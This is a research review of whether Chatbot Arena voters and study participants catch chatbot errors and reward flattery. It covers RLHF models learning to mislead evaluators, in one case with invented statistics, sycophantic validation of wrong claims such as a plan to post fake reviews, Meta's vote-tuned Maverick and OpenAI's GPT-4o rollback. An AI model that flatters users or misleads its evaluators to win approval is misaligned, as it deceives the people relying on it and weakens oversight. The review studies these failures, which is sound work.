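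In the other two experiments, participants chose between a confident false answer about a recent event and an admission that ChatGPT might not know. The instructions said that one answer was false. Participants still preferred the falsehood in 247 of 355 choices (70%), which chance does not explain even when each person is counted only once. When they then had to judge a sentence from their chosen answer, the figure was 68%. Of those who chose the falsehood, 85% judged the sentence correctly, so most were not confused about what they had picked.

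This suggests that even if more arena voters detected a confident falsehood, it might not lose many votes when the only alternative is "I don't know". The result is weaker evidence about choices between a false answer and a true one, because the honest answer in this experiment contained no information. Participants also had no need to know what had happened at the event, whereas someone planning a journey around a train strike would presumably not want an invented date. In their comments, participants said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance, and they rated accuracy as more important than confidence.

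### How sure people are

People can fail to reject a wrong answer even when they have some doubt about it. To measure that doubt, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with one AI answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

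The multiple-choice questions covered subjects such as physics and history, with answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The others were trivia questions that participants were not allowed to look up, with answers from a small version of GPT-4o.

A person is well calibrated if, of all the answers they call 80% likely to be right, about 80% are right. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and calculated

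calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |confidence_k − accuracy_k|.

Here n_k is the number of estimates in band k, N is the total, and the other two terms are the average confidence and the accuracy in that band. For GPT-3.5's answers, people's error was about 0.29, so their confidence typically missed the true accuracy by 29 percentage points, and it was mostly too high. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were much closer to the true accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap.

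People look more overconfident when the model is wrong more often. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, and only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would trust these answers too much, but the same level of trust might be about right in daily life.

Another measure, which avoids this problem, is how often participants gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. They did so 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. A voter who followed such estimates would choose the correct answer in about 59% of battles, the same rate as Wu and Aji's crowdworkers when faced with major errors. But the measure compares answers to different questions, so participants never saw the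 two contradict each other.

Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging answers about it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they went along with the model. When they overruled it, they often rejected a correct answer. The model had been right in 39% of these cases, and the participants were right in 33%.

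Another 179 participants saw altered explanations. Each answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each of these openings was paired with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34 words.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging answers. People rated a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none. The difference is too small to matter, though if anything, the explanations distracted them.

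Stated uncertainty was much more useful to people. They trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure", and that less than "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they can use accurate warnings about uncertainty. But the regressions on Arena data found that answers which admit uncertainty tend to lose votes, so a developer that trains on votes has little reason to add such warnings.

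### Checking with evidence

People judge claims more accurately when they can consult evidence, but consulting it takes time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be difficult, using facts from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims, while others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both for each claim. There was no time limit.

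| What the crowdworker saw | All claims correctly judged | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The last two columns divide the same claims by whether ChatGPT explained them correctly, even for groups that never saw its explanation. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people without help did no better than chance, and seeing its explanation lowered their accuracy well below that. People who saw explanations spent about as long on wrong ones as on right ones. Many said they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT, or that its quotations from the passages had convinced them.

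Reading the passages led to fewer bad mistakes but took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute with ChatGPT's explanation. An average text battle on Arena contains about ten claims, so checking them all at 2.5 minutes each would take about 25 minutes, even if somebody had already found the relevant passages. Many of Arena's claims are probably easier to check, but few casual voters would spend even a quarter of that time.

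Another group in the experiment saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, much like an arena battle between contradictory answers. This made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, so the arena layout may offer some protection. But their overall accuracy was no better than with the Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT also had to argue for both sides whatever the facts, which sometimes made the wrong explanation obvious. In one case, it argued that Neptune does not have more than 13 moons because it has 14. If two models gave contradictory answers without being told to, both would probably sound more sensible.

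Programmers who checked answers thoroughly still missed many errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with identically formatted human answers from Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. They could run the code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow itself, and all of them tested at least some code. Each got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or about four minutes per pair of answers, a pace similar to that of the graduate students who re-labelled Arena's early battles.

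The twelve participants failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers. Afterwards, seven said that ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. A sample this small would have revealed only a strong link. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also relied heavily on outward signs of quality, such as length, formality and the number of citations.

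The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time, which is reassuring because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time, so they evidently did not choose among its answers based on accuracy.

### Judging against the clock

Training models on human judgements may make their errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

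For the texts, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programs, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. A confident correct decision earned $9 and a confident wrong one $1.

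One of the question-answering models learned from a system that predicted real votes on Chatbot Arena. The other models learned from task-specific judgements or, for programming, from whether their code passed two simple tests.

| What the model learned from | Wrong answers caught before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 53% | 30% |
| Judgements of answers about texts | 59% | 35% |
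| Simple tests of programs | 70% | 52% |

The table shows the share of wrong answers people caught, calculated by subtracting the reported share they accepted from 100%. After a model was trained on Arena votes, people approved its answers 9 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more accurate. Someone guessing would catch half of the wrong answers, so reading the model's argument left people who caught 30% worse off than if they had guessed. In one case, a trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed, citing the statistics as the reason.

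The time limit probably matters a great deal for the questions about texts. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. At the reading speed assumed earlier, one passage would take

5,000 × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 16 minutes,

and the evaluators had three. They could search the passage for a few key sentences, but otherwise had to rely on the model's argument. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a loss of effort does not explain the change.

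Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported major bugs in the code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they believe made the training unrealistic and unusually likely to reward tricks instead of good answers. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. According to a commenter on the forum post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the set-up was realistic. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

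If they are right, the table is poor evidence that normal training on Arena votes makes errors harder to catch. It still shows that the evaluators accepted many wrong arguments, however those arguments were produced. Even in the column for answers before training, which depends least on the disputed code, evaluators who were paid more for being right accepted 30% to 47% of wrong answers.

### How these tasks differ from an arena vote

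None of these experiments used casual voters judging answers to their own questions.

| Study | Who took part | What they judged | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Errors in two answers at a time | No limit reported | £0.60 per pair |
| Wu and Aji | Crowdworkers and experts | The better of two answers | At least 20 seconds for crowdworkers | Paid; rate not reported |
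| Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues | Crowdworkers | The preferred of two answers, with falsehoods disclosed | About 3 minutes in total | $0.50 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Crowdworkers | How likely one answer was to be right | About 25 or 40 minutes for 40 questions | $5 or $8 |
| Si and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Whether one claim was true | No limit | At least $14 an hour |
| *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* | Programmers | Correctness of two answers, then a preference | 20 minutes in total | Not reported |
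| Wen and colleagues | Freelancers and students | Whether one answer was right | 3 or 10 minutes | More for correct decisions |

Most participants in these experiments had to think about accuracy. Arena doesn't require that of its voters, so they may catch fewer errors. The exception is Wu and Aji's first round, which asked crowdworkers only which answer was better. They did badly, but they also did badly when asked about accuracy.

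Seeing two answers side by side should help arena voters catch errors, as Si and colleagues' experiment suggests, but only if they read enough of both to find a contradiction.

It is harder to say how asking their own questions affects people's ability to catch errors. A programmer fixing a bug can run both suggestions to see which one works, and has a reason to do so. Someone asking about an unfamiliar illness is just as motivated, but may know less than a paid participant who happens to be a nurse. Arena also attracts people who test models with questions they can already answer, and they should catch more errors than any of these crowds.

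In the experiments by Steyvers, Si and Wen and their colleagues, people judged a single answer or claim that was either right or wrong. On Arena, an answer with an error now typically contains one false claim among several true ones, so a voter could correctly judge the answer mostly reliable and still miss the false claim.

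## Whether votes and ratings reward agreement and flattery

Unlike most participants in those experiments, Arena voters can include their own beliefs, plans or grievances in the prompt. If they favour whichever model takes their side, a model can gain votes by agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded how much each chatbot answer validated what the user had said, then compared the grades with which answers people chose.

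### How the study graded agreement

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections of human judgements. The Arena examples are votes by its users. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries picked one answer out of four, and the researchers split each choice into pairs.

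An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the grading. It first picked out the user's claims in each conversation, and the researchers kept only conversations with at least one. These include factual claims, moral judgements, complaints about other people and users' opinions of their own work.

Gemini gave each claim one of seven labels: valid ("the Earth orbits the Sun"), invalid because evidence refutes it ("the Great Wall of China is visible from space"), partially valid, unsupported ("turmeric cures arthritis"), contested ("remote work is more productive"), a matter of faith or values, or unverifiable ("my boss yelled at me today").

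It then placed each answer on a scale from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. Omission means leaving out an awkward concern, which counts as closer to agreement than neutrality does. The main result is the margin in favour of the more validating answer:

margin = P(chosen answer more validating) − P(chosen answer less validating)

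| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen answer more validating | Equal | Chosen answer less validating | Margin | More validating answer's win rate when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column, newly calculated from the published shares, shows that Arena's voters and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had the same leaning. The margin is larger in HH-RLHF only because it had fewer equal pairs.

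A win rate of 59% is close to the 58% that Findeis and colleagues found for the more verbose answer in Arena. They reported a strength of 0.04 for agreeing with the user, which is the same kind of measure and corresponds to a margin of about 4 points. This figure may be lower because they included conversations in which the user made no claim.

The margins are raw differences, not corrected for length or formatting. The two answers in an Arena comparison also usually come from different models, so a validating answer may have won because a better model wrote it.

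### When the user is wrong

Much of the preference for validation comes from cases where the user is right, and agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The test for sycophancy is whether that preference disappears or reverses when the user is wrong.

| What the user claimed | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claim | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid claim about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
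| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid claim of any kind, from a user open to criticism | −3.5 | +6.7 | +4.1 |

Arena's voters leaned furthest towards validation on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Such a prompt might resemble one of the researchers' own examples, in which a landlord ignored black mould for months and the tenant's daughter fell ill, so the tenant plans to wreck the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. A sycophantic answer says that this is just sharing what happened. A better one sympathises, then suggests a single honest review with evidence. An angry parent might vote for the sycophantic answer.

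The researchers report only categories with more than 100 pairs. Even with only 100, chance would rarely move the margin by more than about 17 points, so the +23.4 is unlikely to be due to chance, though the +3.4 and −2.3 in the other datasets could easily be.

The +23.4 is harder to interpret. Gemini labelled each conversation by its least valid claim, and the average Arena conversation contained 2.5 claims. A conversation in this category therefore contains an invalid claim and a moral claim, but these may be different claims. Answers that challenge a moral view may also lecture the user or refuse to help, and some voters may have rejected them for that reason. Findeis and colleagues report that Arena voters tend to reject refusals and avoidant answers.

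There is little evidence on invalid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no separate margin for them in Arena. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the margin was +10.1, so that group also tended to prefer answers that validated false statements. But the figure comes from 375 pairs, or only about 125 choices, and chance could shift it by 7 to 12 points.

The most encouraging result for Arena concerns users who seemed open to criticism, for example because they asked for it or phrased their claim as a question. The margin in favor of the more validating answer was +13.4 when these users made valid claims and −3.5 when they made invalid ones, so they slightly preferred the less validating answer when they were wrong. That 17-point difference suggests that voters respond to whether they are right, at least when they want to know. It could also arise without anyone noticing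 a correction, if the models that correct users are better in other ways.

Voters who seemed defensive or signalled that they wanted support favoured validation more strongly, by 21.8 points even when their claims were valid. The margin also rose with the potential harm of a wrong response, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes.

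### Wrong agreement and wrong contradiction

The 0-to-6 scale measures how much an answer agrees, whether or not it should. Gemini also flagged answers for inappropriate agreement when they did not challenge a claim that needed correcting. This measure is closer to sycophancy, and the preference for flagged answers was much weaker, with a margin of 2.0 points in Arena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

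In 80% of Arena's pairs, both answers had the same flag. When only one answer was flagged, it won about 55% of the time. The formula used earlier for factual errors gives a rough detection rate from this figure. If voters who missed the fault were equally likely to choose either answer, the rate would be negative, which is impossible, so something about the flagged answers must have attracted votes. If style or the pleasure of agreement led those voters to choose the flagged answer 65% of the time, about 15% of voters noticed the fault and voted against it.

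Voters penalized the opposite fault, strongly challenging a valid claim, much more heavily. When only one of Arena's two answers did this, it won 26% of the time. Wrongly agreeing with the user did not lower a model's win rate on average. A developer that cared only about votes would therefore have its model agree with the user whenever a claim's validity was unclear.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable, because people who are right can often tell that an answer contradicting them is wrong. The 26% may therefore reflect many voters who caught a real error, along with some who simply disliked being contradicted.

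All these figures depend on Gemini's grading. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand, and Gemini's labels matched their majority view on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, Gemini flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so it is probably too strict.

Two other AI models re-graded many of the pairs and found overall margins of 9.2 and 10.2 points for Arena, close to the original 8.6. But any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more validating, or that the two answers were equal, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. Random grading mistakes tend to shrink a margin, so the real preference may be somewhat stronger. The re-grading covered only the overall margins, not the breakdown by type of claim, so the +23.4 is less certain than the +8.6.

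### Why the groups of raters differ

Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts and choose whichever they prefer. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests, so they had less reason to feel defensive than people judging answers to their own prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have thought more explicitly about values as they judged because they were contributing to a dataset about differences in values. A person might enjoy hearing that they were right to cut off a friend, yet disapprove when a chatbot says the same to a stranger.

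The conversations also differ between datasets. In Community Alignment, 37% involved the user's view of themselves, compared with 10% in Arena. Arena had more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement. Language does not explain the contrast, because the English part of Community Alignment had a margin of only 0.7 points.

No group judged another group's answers, so differences between the groups could come from the people, the task, or both. Arena is the relevant dataset for casual voters, and its voters showed the strongest preference for answers that validated invalid moral claims.

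Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that human preferences teach models to flatter. They add that sensible votes could still have this effect. If people mostly reward agreement when they are right, training may teach the model to agree in general.

Training can also enlarge a small preference. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on an AI judge's scores. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and told the judge to reward either the value or its opposite. To reward social harmony, the judge was told to favour answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. After 10 training steps, models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained towards the opposites. After 1,000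 steps, the gap was 3 points. Because the judge was an AI model, the experiment does not show how much Arena's own margin would grow in training.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that won votes

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 but promoted the Arena result of a different, experimental version. The experimental version ranked second, or fifth when Arena controlled for style, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

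Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Meta's Maverick model. It said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Willison also quotes a speaker from Meta, who said it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top of the leaderboard, and that the released model had no such tuning.

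Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and had an AI model compare the two sets of answers. The experimental version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs, used more bold and italics in at least 96%, and sounded more enthusiastic in at least 95%. It also engaged more with the user and was slightly worse at following formatting instructions.

The battles therefore give strong evidence of padding, but the evidence of praise is more anecdotal. One commenter on the newsletter thezvi wrote that it was hard to find a Maverick answer that didn't open by calling the question insightful or something similar. Compliments to the user are among the 40 traits that Findeis and colleagues can measure, but not among the five largest differences they list between the two versions.

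Praise is hard to separate from the rest of an answer. LMArena published one "very positive" answer to a question about which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. The answer includes praise for the question ("very specific and delightful"), emojis and the name James Dean, followed by several paragraphs of anecdotes and a list of sources. Someone who votes for such an answer could be rewarding the compliment, the enthusiasm, the detail or the apparent evidence.

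Style control moved the experimental version down three places, while 30 places separated it from the public version. The rest of the gap may not be due to tone or praise. Style control adjusts for the average effect of length and formatting across all models, which may not fit an extreme case. Meta's tuning may also have made the answers more useful, and neither ranking measured their accuracy.

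The experimental version also fell when LMArena corrected for emojis and tone as well as length and formatting. But when LMArena left length and formatting out of its regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, so some of voters' apparent preference for enthusiasm may be a preference for the longer, more formatted answers it appears in.

Even answers with a very negative emotional tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to people who ask a chatbot to mock them, so these voters may have been rewarding the model for doing what they asked.

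Compliments do not seem necessary for winning votes. On the strength scale, where 0 means the same as GPT-4o, Findeis and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.55 for complimenting the user and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.03. With a Claude model as the judge, the scores were 0.49 and 0.14. Arena's voters have still preferred Google's later models to the 2.5 series.

The Maverick case shows that a developer can tune a model to win votes, and that the model's padding and enthusiasm did not keep it out of second place. It provides little evidence about whether voters reward agreement with false premises, because the comparison of the two versions did not isolate prompts that contained them.

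### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and four days later it started a full rollback. The feedback came from ChatGPT users instead of arena voters. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

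When training a ChatGPT update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It later concluded that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Such tests track ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people use the product. The results suggested that users liked the update.

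Some of OpenAI's expert testers liked the model less than users did and said it felt slightly off. According to the company, they were more concerned about changes in tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company went with the users' view and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The New York Times gave a different account of the experts' warning, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for tone called the model too sycophantic and argued against releasing it, but managers overruled them because users in the A/B test came back more often.

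If the newspaper is right, specialists recognised the flattery, while the user data favoured the flattering chatbot. This does not show that users missed the flattery. Return visits measure habit better than judgement, and people may come back to a chatbot they know is flattering them.

Many people noticed after the release and complained publicly, and within two days OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. The critics may still have been a small minority. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so 1% would be 5 million people, enough for a loud backlash but too few to change an average rating much.

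People also tire of flattery. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy being told that their question is brilliant, then grow suspicious when they hear the same about their tenth. Arena's voters rarely talk to one anonymous model for that long, so they have little chance to learn that it praises everyone. But they can see the praise next to another answer that may have none.

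OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test or the ratings, so its accounts don't show how strongly users preferred the update, or whether they did so because it agreed with them, because of its tone or for some other reason. The company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Memory alone can make a model more agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Some of the flattery in April 2025 may therefore have come from ChatGPT's memory of its users rather than from their ratings.

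## Experiments on whether people notice flattery and false premises

People often miss a false premise even when they know the truth. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most said two, although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. A common explanation, called partial matching, is that people compare a question only roughly with what they remember, and Moses, another Old Testament figure, is similar enough to Noah. People do notice the error when the name fits badly, as Nixon does.

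Someone who mistakenly types "Moses" instead of "Noah" into an arena could therefore read two answers that both say "two" and see nothing wrong. If one answer mentions Noah, the visitor only has to accept the correction rather than spot the mistake, which is easy for people who know the story but harder for people who believe the false premise.

### A correction against a persuasive falsehood

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied how chatbots respond to users' mistakes and which responses people prefer. They credited famous poems to the wrong poets and asked five chatbots to analyse the poems. The chatbots often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the right poet when asked.

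The researchers then looked for signs that human judgements encourage this. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, on 23 features such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how each feature affected the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a probability. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthful answers also had an advantage.

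Sharma and colleagues tested the preference directly with 266 misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers then chose the better of two replies, one that explained why the user was wrong and one that argued persuasively that the user was right. Five people judged each pair, making 1,330 choices in all.

People tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability the AI model Claude 2 gave each misconception of being true. The easiest misconceptions included the idea that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the idea that the sun looks yellow from space.

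The study's most striking percentages come from a preference model, the software that predicts human choices during training, rather than from people. The model chose the persuasive falsehood over a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It chose the falsehood over a correction with an explanation 45% of the time at the hardest level. Crowdworkers never saw the bare corrections, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to them.

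The experiment favoured the false replies over the corrections. A model instructed to deceive people wrote 4,096 versions of each false reply, and the experiment used the one that a preference model scored highest. The corrections were not selected this way. The crowdworkers were also told not to check facts elsewhere, whereas arena voters can use a search engine.

The test was also easier than an arena vote because the crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the crowdworkers' judgements more reliable. Some crowdworkers probably shared a few of the misconceptions, but none had to admit a mistake of their own.

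Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that we are in the middle of an epidemic of sleep loss. A crowdworker who preferred the reply defending one of these claims did not necessarily miss a falsehood. The researchers call the collection a proof of concept and say that some of its statements may be true. Each difficulty level has only about 166 choices, so small differences between neighbouring levels could be due to chance.

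The researchers also combined the five choices on each pair by majority vote. If each person picks the correction 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks it 84% of the time. People probably fall for the same persuasive falsehoods, which would make the gain smaller. On Arena, a single visitor judges each battle, so nobody can outvote a visitor who believes the falsehood.

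### Novices who used both kinds of chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave participants a reason to want good advice, unlike crowdworkers judging a stranger's misconception, who have nothing at stake. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on each program with a chatbot's help.

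Each student used one chatbot for the first program and another for the second. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes from another AI model about the student's misconceptions. One chatbot had instructions to agree with the student, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected the misconceptions.

The agreeable chatbot was much less useful. Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement, from the faulty program's performance to its performance with every error fixed, when they used the corrective chatbot, and 5% when they used the agreeable one. Results varied widely between students, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.003). The corrective chatbot also made students less confident in their wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one had no clear effect on that confidence.

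Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Twelve had noticed none, and five mentioned things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Only seven, or 29%, described anything related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot simply confirming their ideas. The researchers' headline figure is the 71% who did not. With only 24 students, the share of similar people who would notice sycophancy could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

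Students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. But they said the corrective one helped them consider more alternatives, and that they were more engaged and improved the program more when using it. So they had some sense that one session had gone better, even if most did not connect this with the chatbot's willingness to disagree.

Some participants blamed themselves. One student thought the session with the agreeable chatbot had gone worse because the student's own questions were irrelevant or uninformed. This was a reasonable guess, since the two sessions involved different programs and different questions. Arena voters send the same prompt to both models, so they cannot attribute a difference between the answers to having asked one model worse questions.

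Knowing that chatbots flatter people did not seem to help students much in noticing it. Bo and colleagues identify participants by number, so readers can compare their answers. Of the twelve students who described chatbots in everyday life changing their answers to agree with the user, four noticed the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve.

One student wrongly believed that a program was not overfitting, or learning the training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The corrective chatbot said plainly that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored this and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability, still convinced that it was wrong. In an arena, a voter who reasoned this way would vote against the true answer because it contained the correction.

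### Lower ratings for the chatbot that disagrees

Another experiment suggests that people may commonly give lower ratings to a chatbot that disagrees with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth was the model's default. Participants discussed three contested proposals, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with their version and then rated it.

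The researchers separately measured how well each version kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong ones.

| Version | Correct answers after pushback | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
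| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The last two columns show adjusted differences on five-point scales. Participants found the accuracy-first version least respectful and least satisfying, and trusted it less than the default.

These participants discussed proposals that have no correct answer, and the accuracy figures come from a different test that they never saw. Their ratings therefore show only that they liked the accuracy-first version less when talking about opinions, not that they preferred falsehoods to facts.

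They may also have disliked the chatbot's tone. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed and how warmly it spoke, so they cannot separate the two effects. A chatbot that corrected people warmly might have lost much less approval.

Neither sycophantic version got better ratings than the default, perhaps because the default was already very agreeable. On three tests, the default sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, while an unbiased model would do so about half the time. Participants may also have expected a chatbot to be agreeable.

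In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and received feedback on their own drafts, a more natural setting for flattery. Those using the accuracy-first version added an average of about 15 words to each draft, and those using the mildly sycophantic version added about 7. An AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails, so participants would have had little chance of noticing from the result if softer feedback had left out useful criticism.

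### Whether flattering chatbots seem objective

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that participants often described a sycophantic chatbot as impartial, which is a more direct sign that people miss sycophancy. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a version instructed to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other half got one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

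After eight rounds of conversation, people who had used the sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In written comments, participants often called sycophantic versions "objective", "fair" or "honest".

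According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people described the other version that way about as often. Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work, said in its announcement that this suggests users could not tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable.

The comments don't fully support that conclusion. The other version was not objective either, since it was instructed to disapprove of whatever the person had done. If people called both versions objective equally often, they may have been equally wrong about both. A comment that doesn't mention objectivity is also weak evidence of what its writer thought. And because each participant used only one version, they could not compare the two.

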